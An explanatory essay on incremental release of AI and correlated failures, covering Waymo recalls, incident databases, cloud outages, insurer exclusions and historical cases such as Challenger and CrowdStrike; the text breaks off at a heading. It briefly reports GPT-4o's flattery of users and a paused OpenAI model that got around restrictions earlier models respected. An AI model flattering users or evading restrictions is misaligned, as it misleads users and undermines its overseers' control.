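Waymo's expansion to freeways exposed a different weakness. In 2026 some of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, and the company issued a recall, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The problem continued, and in November California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

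Days later Waymo issued two more recalls, one because its cars entered closed freeway lanes and the other because they failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that Waymo knew of 11 entries into closed lanes but had no final fix, so it kept its cars off freeways.

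Incremental release let Waymo withdraw freeway driving and keep serving passengers on city streets, because freeway driving had been a separate step. But the company's excellent record on city streets was weak evidence about its safety on freeways, which its crash comparison leaves out.

### Counting years instead of miles

Miles driven are a good measure of ordinary crashes, because each trip is another chance for a mistake, but a poor measure of failures that affect a whole fleet. If 800 cars drive through the same power cut, they provide evidence about only one power cut. Doubling the fleet doubles the miles driven each year, but not the number of earthquakes, lost connections or software releases that the company has experienced.

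Waymo has offered driverless rides to the public for about six years. Even if no shared fault has made many of its cars crash at once in that time, the record rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one such event every two years. The fleet was also much smaller than today's for most of that period. The real rate may be far lower, but the evidence for that has to come from the system's design, simulations and emergency drills.

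Installing updates in stages, as Waymo did with the school-bus correction, does not protect against a fault that every car already has and that only an unusual event will trigger. The fleet-wide failures so far have mostly left cars standing still or breaking traffic rules, which gave companies time to correct them. The crash record is strong evidence that Waymo's gradual expansion has prevented injuries on city streets, but it cannot show that the next fleet-wide failure will be as mild.

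## What incident records, outages and insurers show

Few uses of AI have records as good as those for robotaxi crashes. Laws that require companies to report other AI accidents are narrow. In the European Union, they cover only "high-risk" systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's law covers only a handful of leading developers and that neither government has to publish the reports. Researchers therefore rely mainly on databases of news stories, which are better at showing what kinds of harm occur than how often or how severely. Outages and insurance policies provide more direct evidence about failures that affect many people at once.

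### How the databases work

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, collects events in which AI allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether to include it. By spring 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent 84% of them.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, uses software instead. It draws on a media-monitoring service that, according to OECD, scans 150,000 news sources. Language models then sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, as OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains. Hazards are defined broadly, as anything that could plausibly lead to harm. In a run of 17 entries dated December 1 and 2, 2026, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*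 labeled nine as hazards, including Elon Musk warning in interviews that AI might cause human extinction.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its cases from the AI Incident Database. It uses a language model to read the reports and rate each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for several types of harm, such as physical injury and financial loss. These severity ratings make it the most relevant of the three to tail risk.

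### What the counts leave out

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The OECD's monthly count of incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026.

Both databases were still growing quickly in 2026. The AI Incident Database added 108 entries between November 2025 and January 2026 and 148 between May and July, and its numbering had reached Incident 1697 by late September. The OECD's total, which includes hazards, rose from about 17,000 in mid-September to about 19,600 in early December.

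These are counts of entries added, and many of the entries concern older events. The 148 added between May and July, for example, include a wrongful arrest from 2021. Daniel Atherton, who edits the AI Incident Database's roundups, warns in *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) that clusters of entries partly reflect what the editors chose to research. After seeing reports of fake election videos in Kosovo, Atherton searched for earlier cases there, and at least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than 2 million people.

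Automated collection has the opposite weakness, because it can count one event several times. The OECD's software groups articles published within four days of each other, so a later article about the same event may become a new entry. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for American cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm, they found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained from 2024 and three from 2025.

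Even a perfect count of incidents would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous, because it doesn't account for how much people use AI. ChatGPT's weekly users nearly tripled during 2025, from about 300 million to 850 million. If incidents rose by 55% while the number of users tripled, the rate per user fell by almost half.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate such a rate for conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They combined estimates of chatbot use with OpenAI's figures on how often these conversations occur and how well its models respond.

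| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with such a response | 60% | 33% |

On these estimates, the chatbots became safer per conversation while the total number of bad responses rose by two-thirds. The falling rate suggests that developers were correcting faults, but they were adding users faster than they were reducing the rate. The figures are rough because they assume that other companies' chatbots respond like OpenAI's. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, Mengesha and colleagues gave a 59% probability to their conclusion that exposure was rising while harm per conversation fell.

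The same example shows how much the databases miss. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, while estimates put the number of conversations in the millions. A bad response usually stays private unless it leads to a death, a lawsuit or a public test of the chatbot.

Journalists also tend to cover sudden, dramatic events in English more than slow harms whose victims have no reason to suspect AI. Of the 148 entries added between May and July 2026, 27 concern scams and impersonation, and only five concern jobs, pay, prices or the profiling of applicants. An employer who stops training junior staff because AI does their work may do lasting damage without producing an incident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* explicitly excludes diffuse harms such as the displacement of workers.

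The databases also contain little information about harms that developers prevent. In every year, no more than a few percent of the incidents that the MIT AI Risk Initiative classified happened before deployment. A fault that a developer finds and fixes in a small trial rarely makes the news. The records therefore cannot show how many accidents incremental release has prevented. They also cannot show how many dependencies it has created.

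### Mostly low ratings

The best available data on severity look reassuring at first. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyzes the MIT tracker's ratings of 1,498 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) were rated 1, and only ten (0.7%) were rated 5.

Many of the 1,166 incidents may have had nothing to do with money, so the total does not show how many small financial losses AI caused. The tracker's "negligible" level currently includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated, and the data in the September study appear to do the same. For example, one incident that harmed children is rated 3 for malicious content but 1 for physical harm and for privacy.

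The study's headline result also needs care, because its "concentration" index measures how unevenly incidents are spread over the five ratings and is high when nearly all incidents have the same rating. The index was highest for environmental and infrastructure harms, and Giudici and colleagues suggested that these might deserve a closer look. For environmental harm it is 0.461, close to the 0.462 it would be if every incident had the same rating, and the study's other results show that almost all those ratings are at the bottom of the scale. Giudici and colleagues caution that a high value does not indicate more severe harm.

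The ratings are also uncertain. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their weighted kappa was only 0.31, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Several AI models agreed with the reviewers' final joint ratings at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, but that is a low standard. An earlier spot-check, reported in Mylius's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025), suggested that about a fifth of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

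Errors of this size matter most at the top of the scale. Only ten incidents are rated 5 for direct financial harm, so moving five more up from a 4 would increase the number of catastrophic losses by half, but it would hardly change the impression that most incidents are minor.

The scale also stops at 5. The tracker gives the Boeing 737 MAX entry, which covers two crashes that killed 346 people, a 4 for physical harm, so only one level is left for everything from a somewhat larger accident to the end of civilization. The scale is ordinal too, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad.

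### Why small losses do not reveal the tail

A record of small losses is consistent with both a thin tail, where very large losses are practically impossible, and a heavy tail, where they are rare but make up most of the total. Suppose an ordinary AI incident costs $100,000 on average. In one scenario, no incident costs more than $10 million. In a second, the only difference is that one in 5,000 incidents costs $100 billion.

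A record of 1,500 incidents from the second world has a 74% chance of containing none of the $100 billion losses. It would then look like a record from the first world, although the true average loss is about 200 times as high. Researchers would need about 15,000 incidents to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the large losses. At 362 incidents a year, that would take 41 years.

The example shows only that we cannot use the severity data to tell the two worlds apart. It does not make the second world more likely. We need other evidence, most obviously about whether a single fault could reach enough people to cause such a loss.

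### A few suppliers

Most companies that use AI rent it from a few suppliers. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, a total of 88%. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so its ranking deserves some caution, but the concentration is plausible. Among consumers, OpenAI's share of chatbot use fell from around 80% to around 60% over 2024 and 2025, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The market became less dependent on one company during that time, even as more people came to depend on it.

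The models in turn run on rented computers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google received just over 60% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, according to the market analysts Synergy Research Group. Many websites also route their traffic through a company such as Cloudflare, which filters out attacks. A customer who buys models from two rival developers may therefore still depend on the same cloud or traffic-filtering company for both.

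Suppose each of two models is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both will be down at once for only about 13 minutes a year. But if both depend on a network company that fails for six hours, a customer who uses both models loses them for at least that long.

Financial regulators have examined dependence on shared AI suppliers more closely than most. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that outside suppliers provided a third of the AI uses that firms reported, up from 17% two years earlier. The three most common cloud providers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers named, and the three most common model providers accounted for 44% of the model providers named. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, warned the same year that dependence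 on a few suppliers could spread operational failures, and that similar models could lead firms to trade in the same direction. In October 2025 it found that regulators' efforts to monitor these risks were still at an early stage.

European regulators have begun to supervise some of the suppliers directly. In November 2025 they designated 19 technology companies as critical to the EU's financial sector. The 19 included the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. In January 2026 the British Parliament's Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests, which would at least show how banks would cope if a shared model failed. By December, Denmark's central bank was warning about AI-assisted cyberattacks and the financial sector's exposure to AI companies. So a bank could lose money on its loans to an AI company at the same time as it lost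 the company's services.

Concentration has advantages too, since a large cloud company can afford better security than most of its customers can. Whether concentration makes disasters more likely overall depends on how often shared faults occur and what people can do while those faults last.

### What the outages interrupted

Several large outages in 2025 gave some indication of both. The cloud failures were mostly ordinary software faults unrelated to how a language model reasons, but they interrupted AI services along with other services.

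| Outage | Cause | What it interrupted | How long | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 10, 2025 | Routine update disconnected many of its servers | ChatGPT and products built on OpenAI's models | More than 10 hours | Other developers' models |
| Google Cloud, June 12, 2025 | Faulty code met unexpected blank data | Spotify, Discord and some Cloudflare services | Under three hours for most services, over seven in all | Google switched off the faulty code |
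| Amazon Web Services, October 20, 2025 | Hidden fault in the system that directs traffic to a database | Snapchat, Signal, British banks and many others | About 15 hours | Copies in other regions, for customers that had them |
| Microsoft Azure, October 29, 2025 | Faulty configuration | Microsoft 365, Xbox and Alaska Airlines' online check-in | More than eight hours | Airport staff issued boarding passes |
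| Cloudflare, November 18, 2025 | Oversized file for a system that detects bots | ChatGPT, Claude, X and many other sites | About three hours for most traffic, nearly six in all | Cloudflare restored an earlier file |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Government order | Two Anthropic models | 19 days | Anthropic's other models |

The Google outage is a clear case of a staged release missing a fault. Google had introduced the code region by region, beginning on May 29, and saw no problem. According to the company's incident report, the faulty part of the code never ran during that rollout, because only a certain kind of policy change could trigger it. That change came two weeks later. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and the code crashed almost everywhere at once.

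Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished distributing a switch to turn the code off within 40. This supports the view that developers can correct shared faults quickly. But Google had tested the code region by region without ever testing the condition that would break it, so more stages of the same kind would not have helped.

Microsoft's staged checks failed for a different reason. The company later explained that the crashes began only after a delay, so the faulty configuration passed each check and had spread by the time they appeared. Microsoft's remedies included waiting longer between stages. That works when the delay is minutes, but catching a harm that takes months to appear would mean waiting months between stages.

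Gradual change can make a fault harder to diagnose. Before its November outage, Cloudflare was changing permissions on a group of database servers a few at a time. Every five minutes, the company generated a new file for its bot-detection model, which was good or bad depending on which server produced it. Cloudflare's network therefore kept failing and recovering, which at first led the company to suspect an attack. The outage also took down both ChatGPT and Claude, which are made by rival companies but relied on Cloudflare.

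Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare had another outage, which affected about 28% of its web traffic for 25 minutes. This time an engineer had turned off an internal testing tool through a system that sends changes to the whole network within seconds, without staging. Cloudflare was already reviewing that system after the November outage. The second outage is evidence for incremental release, since a rollout to a few servers would probably have revealed the fault while it affected only a small part of the traffic.

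All these technical outages ended within a day, and customers mostly resumed what they had been doing. They suggest that shared failures are common enough to plan for but have been recoverable so far. The harm depends on whether staff can work without the failed system, as well as on how long the outage lasts. Alaska Airlines' passengers could still get boarding passes because the airline employed people who knew how to issue them. If a company has replaced such staff with AI, the same eight-hour outage could stop its work altogether.

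The length of the Fable suspension also matters because companies prepare for technical failures that last hours, but a legal order, a bankruptcy or a serious safety fault could make a model unavailable for weeks.

Some interruptions in 2026 came from people using AI to attack other systems. Attackers with AI-assisted tools broke into Canadian government networks, leading to temporary shutdowns of public services. In Britain, a cyberattack that probably involved AI disrupted welfare and pension services, and the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to keep two bank accounts, according to entries in the OECD's monitor. A second account is a sensible precaution against an attack on one bank, but it provides less protection if both banks use the same cloud provider.

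### What insurers are excluding

Insurers have a financial reason to think about this kind of shared failure. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims involving any actual or alleged use of AI, which could apply to much of an ordinary company's business. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions.

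Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by one AI supplier that led to 1,000 or 10,000 claims at once.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of making a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will almost never pay more than $150 million in a year, so it can set a price and keep a modest reserve. But if the claims all come from a shared fault that occurs in one year out of 100, it pays nothing in 99 years and $10 billion in the other. The average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer may go bankrupt if the fault occurs before it has collected enough premiums to cover the loss.

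The exclusions have since become easier to adopt. Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These policies cover injuries, property damage and some other claims by outsiders. One version applies to all of these, while another applies only to claims such as defamation and some copyright infringement in advertising. Because the exclusions are optional, two businesses using the same AI system may have very different cover.

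Some insurers still cover AI. Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for AI that performs worse than promised. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy, developed by the company Armilla, that pays for certain losses if an AI product falls below its expected performance. For example, it might pay if a chatbot's accuracy dropped from 95% to 85%. An insurer can measure accuracy before selling the policy and again after a claim.

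Chubb agreed to cover some AI risks but, according to the *Financial Times*, excluded "widespread" incidents, in which a problem with one model affects many customers at the same time. It was willing to insure separate failures but not correlated ones. Supporters and critics of incremental release disagree over a similar distinction. Even if a developer keeps each customer's loss small, the total can be more than an insurer will accept.

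The insurers' caution is good evidence that they do not know how large the accumulated loss could be, but it does not measure that loss. An insurer may exclude a risk because it expects a disaster, has too little data to set a price, fears lawsuits over vague wording in older policies, or wants to sell the same cover separately for an extra premium. Most of these reasons would apply to a new technology even if its worst failures turned out to be mild.

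Insurance would be equally weak evidence of safety, because a policy limits the insurer's payout but not the total loss. A $5 million policy against a fault that does $500 million of damage leaves 99% of the loss with the customer or the victims. To estimate the total loss, insurers would need to know which customers depend on the same model, cloud region and network provider, and how long each could work without them. News databases do not contain this information, and customers often do not know it until something stops working.

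## What other technologies introduced in steps show

AI's record is short, so both sides often argue from older technologies. Small steps are safe only if people see harm in time, they act on it, every release channel uses small steps, and failures stay separate. The histories of medicines, the space shuttle, a computer security product and mortgage securities each test one of these conditions. All four include a disaster, which makes them a biased sample, so the airlines' much better record is a useful check.

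### Medicines and rofecoxib

Drug companies stage their releases more formally than AI developers do. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a company usually tests a new drug on 20 to 100 people, then on several hundred, then on 300 to 3,000. Nicholas Downing and colleagues reviewed the drugs the FDA approved between 2005 and 2012. For a typical approved use, the main trials included 760 patients in total, and only a third of the uses had a main trial lasting six months or more.

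Trials of this size reveal common side effects that appear quickly. They are much worse at detecting when a drug raises the risk of a condition that is already common, as the painkiller rofecoxib did. Merck sold it as Vioxx from 1999, mainly because it was gentler on the stomach than older drugs. More than 80 million people had taken it by the time Merck withdrew it in September 2004.

The trial that ended rofecoxib's sale compared the drug with a placebo in 2,586 people. Those on rofecoxib had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients per year, compared with 0.78 for those on the placebo. If a company gave 1,000 people the drug and 1,000 a placebo for six months, those rates would produce seven or eight events in the drug group and about four in the placebo group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among a million people taking the drug for a year, the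 same rates would produce about 7,200 extra events. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues estimated in 2005 that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

An earlier warning came from a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients, published in 2000, in which 20 people on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with four on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, and the trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group. In 2004, Peter Jüni and colleagues combined the results of many trials and concluded that the danger should have been evident by the end of 2000.

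Tens of millions of people took the painkiller rofecoxib, but the decisive evidence that it raised the risk of heart attacks came from a controlled comparison of fewer than 2,600 people. A doctor whose patient had a heart attack had little reason to suspect a painkiller. The case suggests that wider use doesn't always make harm easier to discover, as Gans's economic model assumes it does.

The same difficulty arises if a chatbot slightly worsens depression or slows learning, because both problems are common without AI. AI developers can run randomized comparisons on millions of users far more cheaply than drug companies can. But a developer may replace a chatbot several times during a three-year trial, while a drug's molecule stays the same, so the drug's results still apply when the trial ends. We can also learn little from drugs about failures that affect everyone at once, since one patient's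 heart attack does not cause another's. The history of rofecoxib is a good reason to keep comparing similar people with and without an AI system long after its release, but it does not show that AI has a hidden harm of similar size.

### The space shuttle

Each of the space shuttle's two booster rockets was built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them against hot gas. At NASA, engineers themselves found damage to these seals, and the flights continued. In January 1986, on the shuttle program's 25th flight, the seals in one joint failed, destroying Challenger 73 seconds after launch and killing all seven people aboard.

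In 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem with the boosters' O-rings back to the shuttle's second flight, when hot gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them. The designers had expected that gas would never reach the rings. As the damage recurred, NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, increased the amount they considered acceptable. By 1984 they had calculated that the gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring would still seal after losing 0.095. They treated the difference as a safety margin. In April 1985 a ring in a booster's nozzle lost 0.171 inches. NASA responded with a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for each of the six flights before Challenger's last.

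The leak test done before each flight probably made the damage more frequent. Technicians forced air into the joints, which could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings. In the first nine flights, when the test pressure was lower, engineers found only one case of damage in the joints between segments. After NASA raised the pressure, they found damage there on more than half of the flights.

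The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, rejected the idea of a safety margin. Allinson (1998) recounts in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* that Feynman compared the rings to a bridge beam with a crack a third of the way through. The bridge does not have a safety factor of three, because the beam should not have cracked at all. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, and Feynman put it at about 1 in 100. The 24 successful flights before the accident ruled out, with 95% confidence, only loss rates above about 12%. By the end of the program, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

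The second was Columbia, in 2003. A piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The shuttle broke apart on its return, killing its crew of seven. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), foam had come off the same part of the tank on 10% of the flights where this could be checked visually. After a large piece hit a booster in October 2002, managers postponed the deadline for correcting the problem until after Columbia's flight. As with the O-rings, engineers examined incidents one at a time and treated each safe return as evidence that the shuttle could tolerate the damage.

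The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the "normalization of deviance". Her account of the Challenger decisions, *Theorizing disaster* (2004), describes a sequence that repeated from launch to launch. Engineers found damage, recognized it as a possible danger, analyzed it, and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The next successful flight turned that decision into a precedent. Senior reviewers saw little of the uncertainty because day-long arguments and thick packages of charts had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the time the evidence reached them.

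Feynman compared the launches to Russian roulette. Vaughan disagreed, because the people involved believed their analysis showed it was safe to fly. She also found that many of the supposed violations followed NASA's rules. For example, a waiver was a documented exception that engineers granted after an extra review. She concluded that the accident resulted from a mistake, not misconduct.

Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, found most of Vaughan's argument persuasive but thought she relied too heavily on people having followed the rules, since people can follow rules and still knowingly take a bad risk. He noted that she had limited access to events at Thiokol, whose engineers had advised against launching in the cold. Allinson was much harsher, arguing that NASA had chosen a joint with known defects and weakened its own safety system, and that the word "mistake"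 hides those choices.

The Columbia board adopted much of Vaughan's explanation, but this is not independent support, because she worked on the board's report and wrote one of its chapters, as she explains in *NASA Revisited*. Still, the two accidents happened 17 years apart, under different administrators, which suggests that replacing a few reckless managers would not have been enough. Allinson is also right that people chose to keep flying before they had repaired the fault.

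AI developers can drift in the same way if they ask only whether each model is about as safe as the last. NASA's written design standard said the rings should not burn, so anyone could see how far the agency had drifted from it. Developers rarely have such an exact standard for a language model's behavior, but they can measure a common fault over millions of conversations, while NASA had only two dozen flights to study. The shuttle's history strongly supports writing down before a release which findings will stop the next one. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that a developer can still stop after many successful releases.

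### CrowdStrike's two channels

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. It released new versions in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it also frequently sent out configuration files that the software used to detect new kinds of attack. Those files went to all customers at once.

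On July 19, 2024, one of these files crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers.

The fault had been in the program since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the files could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. In CrowdStrike's tests and in four earlier files, any value was acceptable for the 21st, so the program never tried to read it. The July file was the first to require a particular value, and computers crashed when the program tried to read the missing 21st. CrowdStrike had trusted the new file partly because the four earlier ones had worked, although none of them had tested the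 part that failed.

CrowdStrike's staged release of the program therefore missed the fault, much as Google's region-by-region release did before its 2025 outage. Also staging the file would almost certainly have caught it, because the crashes began quickly. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others, which staff had to fix by hand. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239, including medical imaging and fetal monitoring, dealt directly with patients. Most services with measured downtime recovered within six hours, but 8% took more than two days. The researchers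 measured the outages over the internet, so they could not tell whether patients were harmed.

CrowdStrike now sends each file to successively larger groups and watches for problems before continuing. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), customers can also delay the files or keep a particular version, and the program can detect repeated crashes and switch to a safe mode. The automatic switch to safe mode is especially useful because it should also help with faults that every stage misses.

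Staging here gives attackers more time to strike before the last group of customers receives protection. But a fault that crashes computers almost immediately should show up in a stage lasting minutes or hours, so the delay can be short.

Besides releasing new models, AI developers change the instructions a model receives, the classifiers that check its answers and the tools it can use. OpenAI's overnight change to GPT-4o's instructions was a sensible emergency measure, but a developer that stages its models and sends other changes to everyone at once leaves the same gap that CrowdStrike did. The main difference is that a bad instruction is harder to notice than a crashed computer, because the chatbot keeps answering. CrowdStrike's experience supports staging every kind of change, at least for faults that appear quickly.

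### Mortgage securities before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold investors claims on the payments in layers. The bottom layer took the first losses, so the top layer would lose money only if many borrowers defaulted. Credit rating agencies gave most top layers a triple-A rating, their highest.

The top layer's safety depended on whether borrowers would default together. Suppose a pool has 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and the top layer loses money if more than 15 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of this is about 1 in 27,000. Now suppose each loan has a 3% chance of default when house prices hold up, which happens nine times out of ten, and a 23% chance when prices fall across the country. The average chance of default is still 5%, and the correlation between any two loans is only about 0.08, but the top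 layer now has almost a 10% chance of losing money.

The agencies assumed some correlation between defaults, but too little. In 2000 the statistician David Li had published a formula that made it easy to use a single number to represent the tendency of loans to default together, but choosing that number was difficult. Gary Witt, a former managing director at the rating agency Moody's, told the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that Moody's had no good model for the correlations between mortgage securities, so its staff "made them up" after asking analysts for their opinions.

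Recent experience was misleading because house prices had been rising. A borrower who could not keep up the payments could usually sell the house or take out a new loan, so there were few defaults, and they seemed to have separate causes, such as divorce or illness.

Banks then combined the riskier layers of many pools into new securities, called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), and the agencies rated much of these triple-A too. This would have spread the risk if the pools had failed separately, but American house prices fell by more than a quarter and the pools failed together. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver reports that the agency Standard & Poor's had estimated a 0.12% chance that a triple-A CDO would default within five years, and that about 28% defaulted. The Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later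 downgraded.

Besides the error in correlation, the models also underestimated the average risk of default, because lenders had been making worse loans. The agencies had an incentive to rate the securities generously, because the banks that created them paid for the ratings.

An AI model shared by thousands of companies could link their failures, much as the national housing market linked mortgage losses. But mortgage losses also spread because banks had borrowed heavily and owed one another money. Companies that share a chatbot usually have no such ties. The comparison supports Taleb's warning that correlations can change abruptly in a crisis, but it doesn't show how correlated AI failures are.

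### The airlines and the problem of remembering only disasters

These cases are famous because they ended badly. Software updates that work don't lead to public inquiries, so anyone who reasons from famous cases will overestimate how often gradual introduction fails.

Leaving out the successes misled NASA too, but in the opposite direction. The night before Challenger's last launch, managers considered whether cold weather damaged the O-rings, but they compared only the flights on which damage had occurred. Those flights had joint temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found a clear pattern when it included the undamaged flights. Damage had occurred on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. The joint temperature at Challenger's last launch was 31°F.

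Medicines have a more complete record than most technologies. In a 2017 study, Downing and colleagues examined 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third later needed a serious new warning or other safety action, but companies withdrew only three for safety reasons. Trials often missed something important, but in most cases doctors could keep using the drug with better information.

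Airlines are an even clearer success. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk per flight of dying in an accident or attack fell 39-fold, from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Air travel grew enormously over the same period.

Part of the improvement came from sharing small failures. In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood its instructions, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. In 1976 NASA started a confidential system for pilots to report near misses, with some protection from penalties if they broke a rule by accident. US regulators also began requiring airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when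 they are too close to the ground.

Better engines, navigation and training made flying safer, and so did investigations and reports, which let every airline learn from one crew's narrow escape. Supporters of incremental release hope the same will happen with AI.

AI developers do not yet have an equivalent system. OpenAI and Anthropic have published useful accounts of some of their failures, but they mostly decide for themselves what to include. Aviation also has advantages that AI lacks. Aircraft designs change slowly, flight recorders preserve evidence, and nobody can overlook a crash. Most importantly, a crash usually destroys one aircraft, so the industry could survive thousands of accidents while it learned. The comparison supports sharing reports of near misses between AI developers, but it helps little with a failure too large for anyone to learn from.

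Even in aviation, manufacturers and regulators can act too slowly when many aircraft share a fault. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed after its software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US regulator then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Regulators grounded the fleet only after a second 737 MAX crashed for the same reason, less than five months after the first.

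## Whether learning from each release still works as AI becomes more capable

AI developers replace their models every few months, so what they learn from one release has to apply to a system that can do things its predecessor could not. Airlines, by contrast, can learn from a near miss because the next flight uses much the same aircraft. Supporters of incremental release expect most lessons to carry over to new models, while critics expect this to stop at about the point where mistakes become irreversible.

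### What carries over from one model to the next

Many lessons from earlier releases have so far applied to later models. OpenAI learned from GPT-4o's users to look for flattery, and in tests GPT-5 was sycophantic less than half as often. OpenAI could also forecast many of a new model's common misbehaviors by replaying conversations with the previous model. The long-running model that OpenAI paused in 2026 is an important exception, because it got around restrictions that had worked on earlier models.

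When AI improves faster, each release differs more from the last, so lessons from one are less likely to apply to the next. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 measuring the pace of progress. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of model ability had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

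Suppose a developer releases a model every four months and the pace of progress doubles. If it keeps to that schedule, each release will be twice as big a step. If harm grows with the square of the step, the year's three releases will do four times as much harm as before. If the developer releases every two months instead, the steps stay the same size, but it has half as long to study each model. It could keep both the smaller steps and the four months of study only if progress slowed.

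### Whether holding models back makes the next step larger

OpenAI has argued since 2023 that releasing weaker systems first lets society adapt while the stakes are low. A related argument is that withholding models causes a bigger shock later. Suppose a model's ability grows by one unit a month. Over a year, monthly releases produce 12 steps of size 1, while a single release in December produces one step of size 12. Under the square rule, where the harm from each step equals the square of its size, the monthly releases do 12 units of harm and the single release does 144.

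Withholding a model creates a backlog of improvements, and so a larger step at the next release, only if the developer keeps improving the model in the meantime. If the developer also stops training, its competitors may still overtake it. Releasing a model can also make later steps larger by drawing money and attention into the field, as the launch of ChatGPT did.

### Slow adoption as a safeguard

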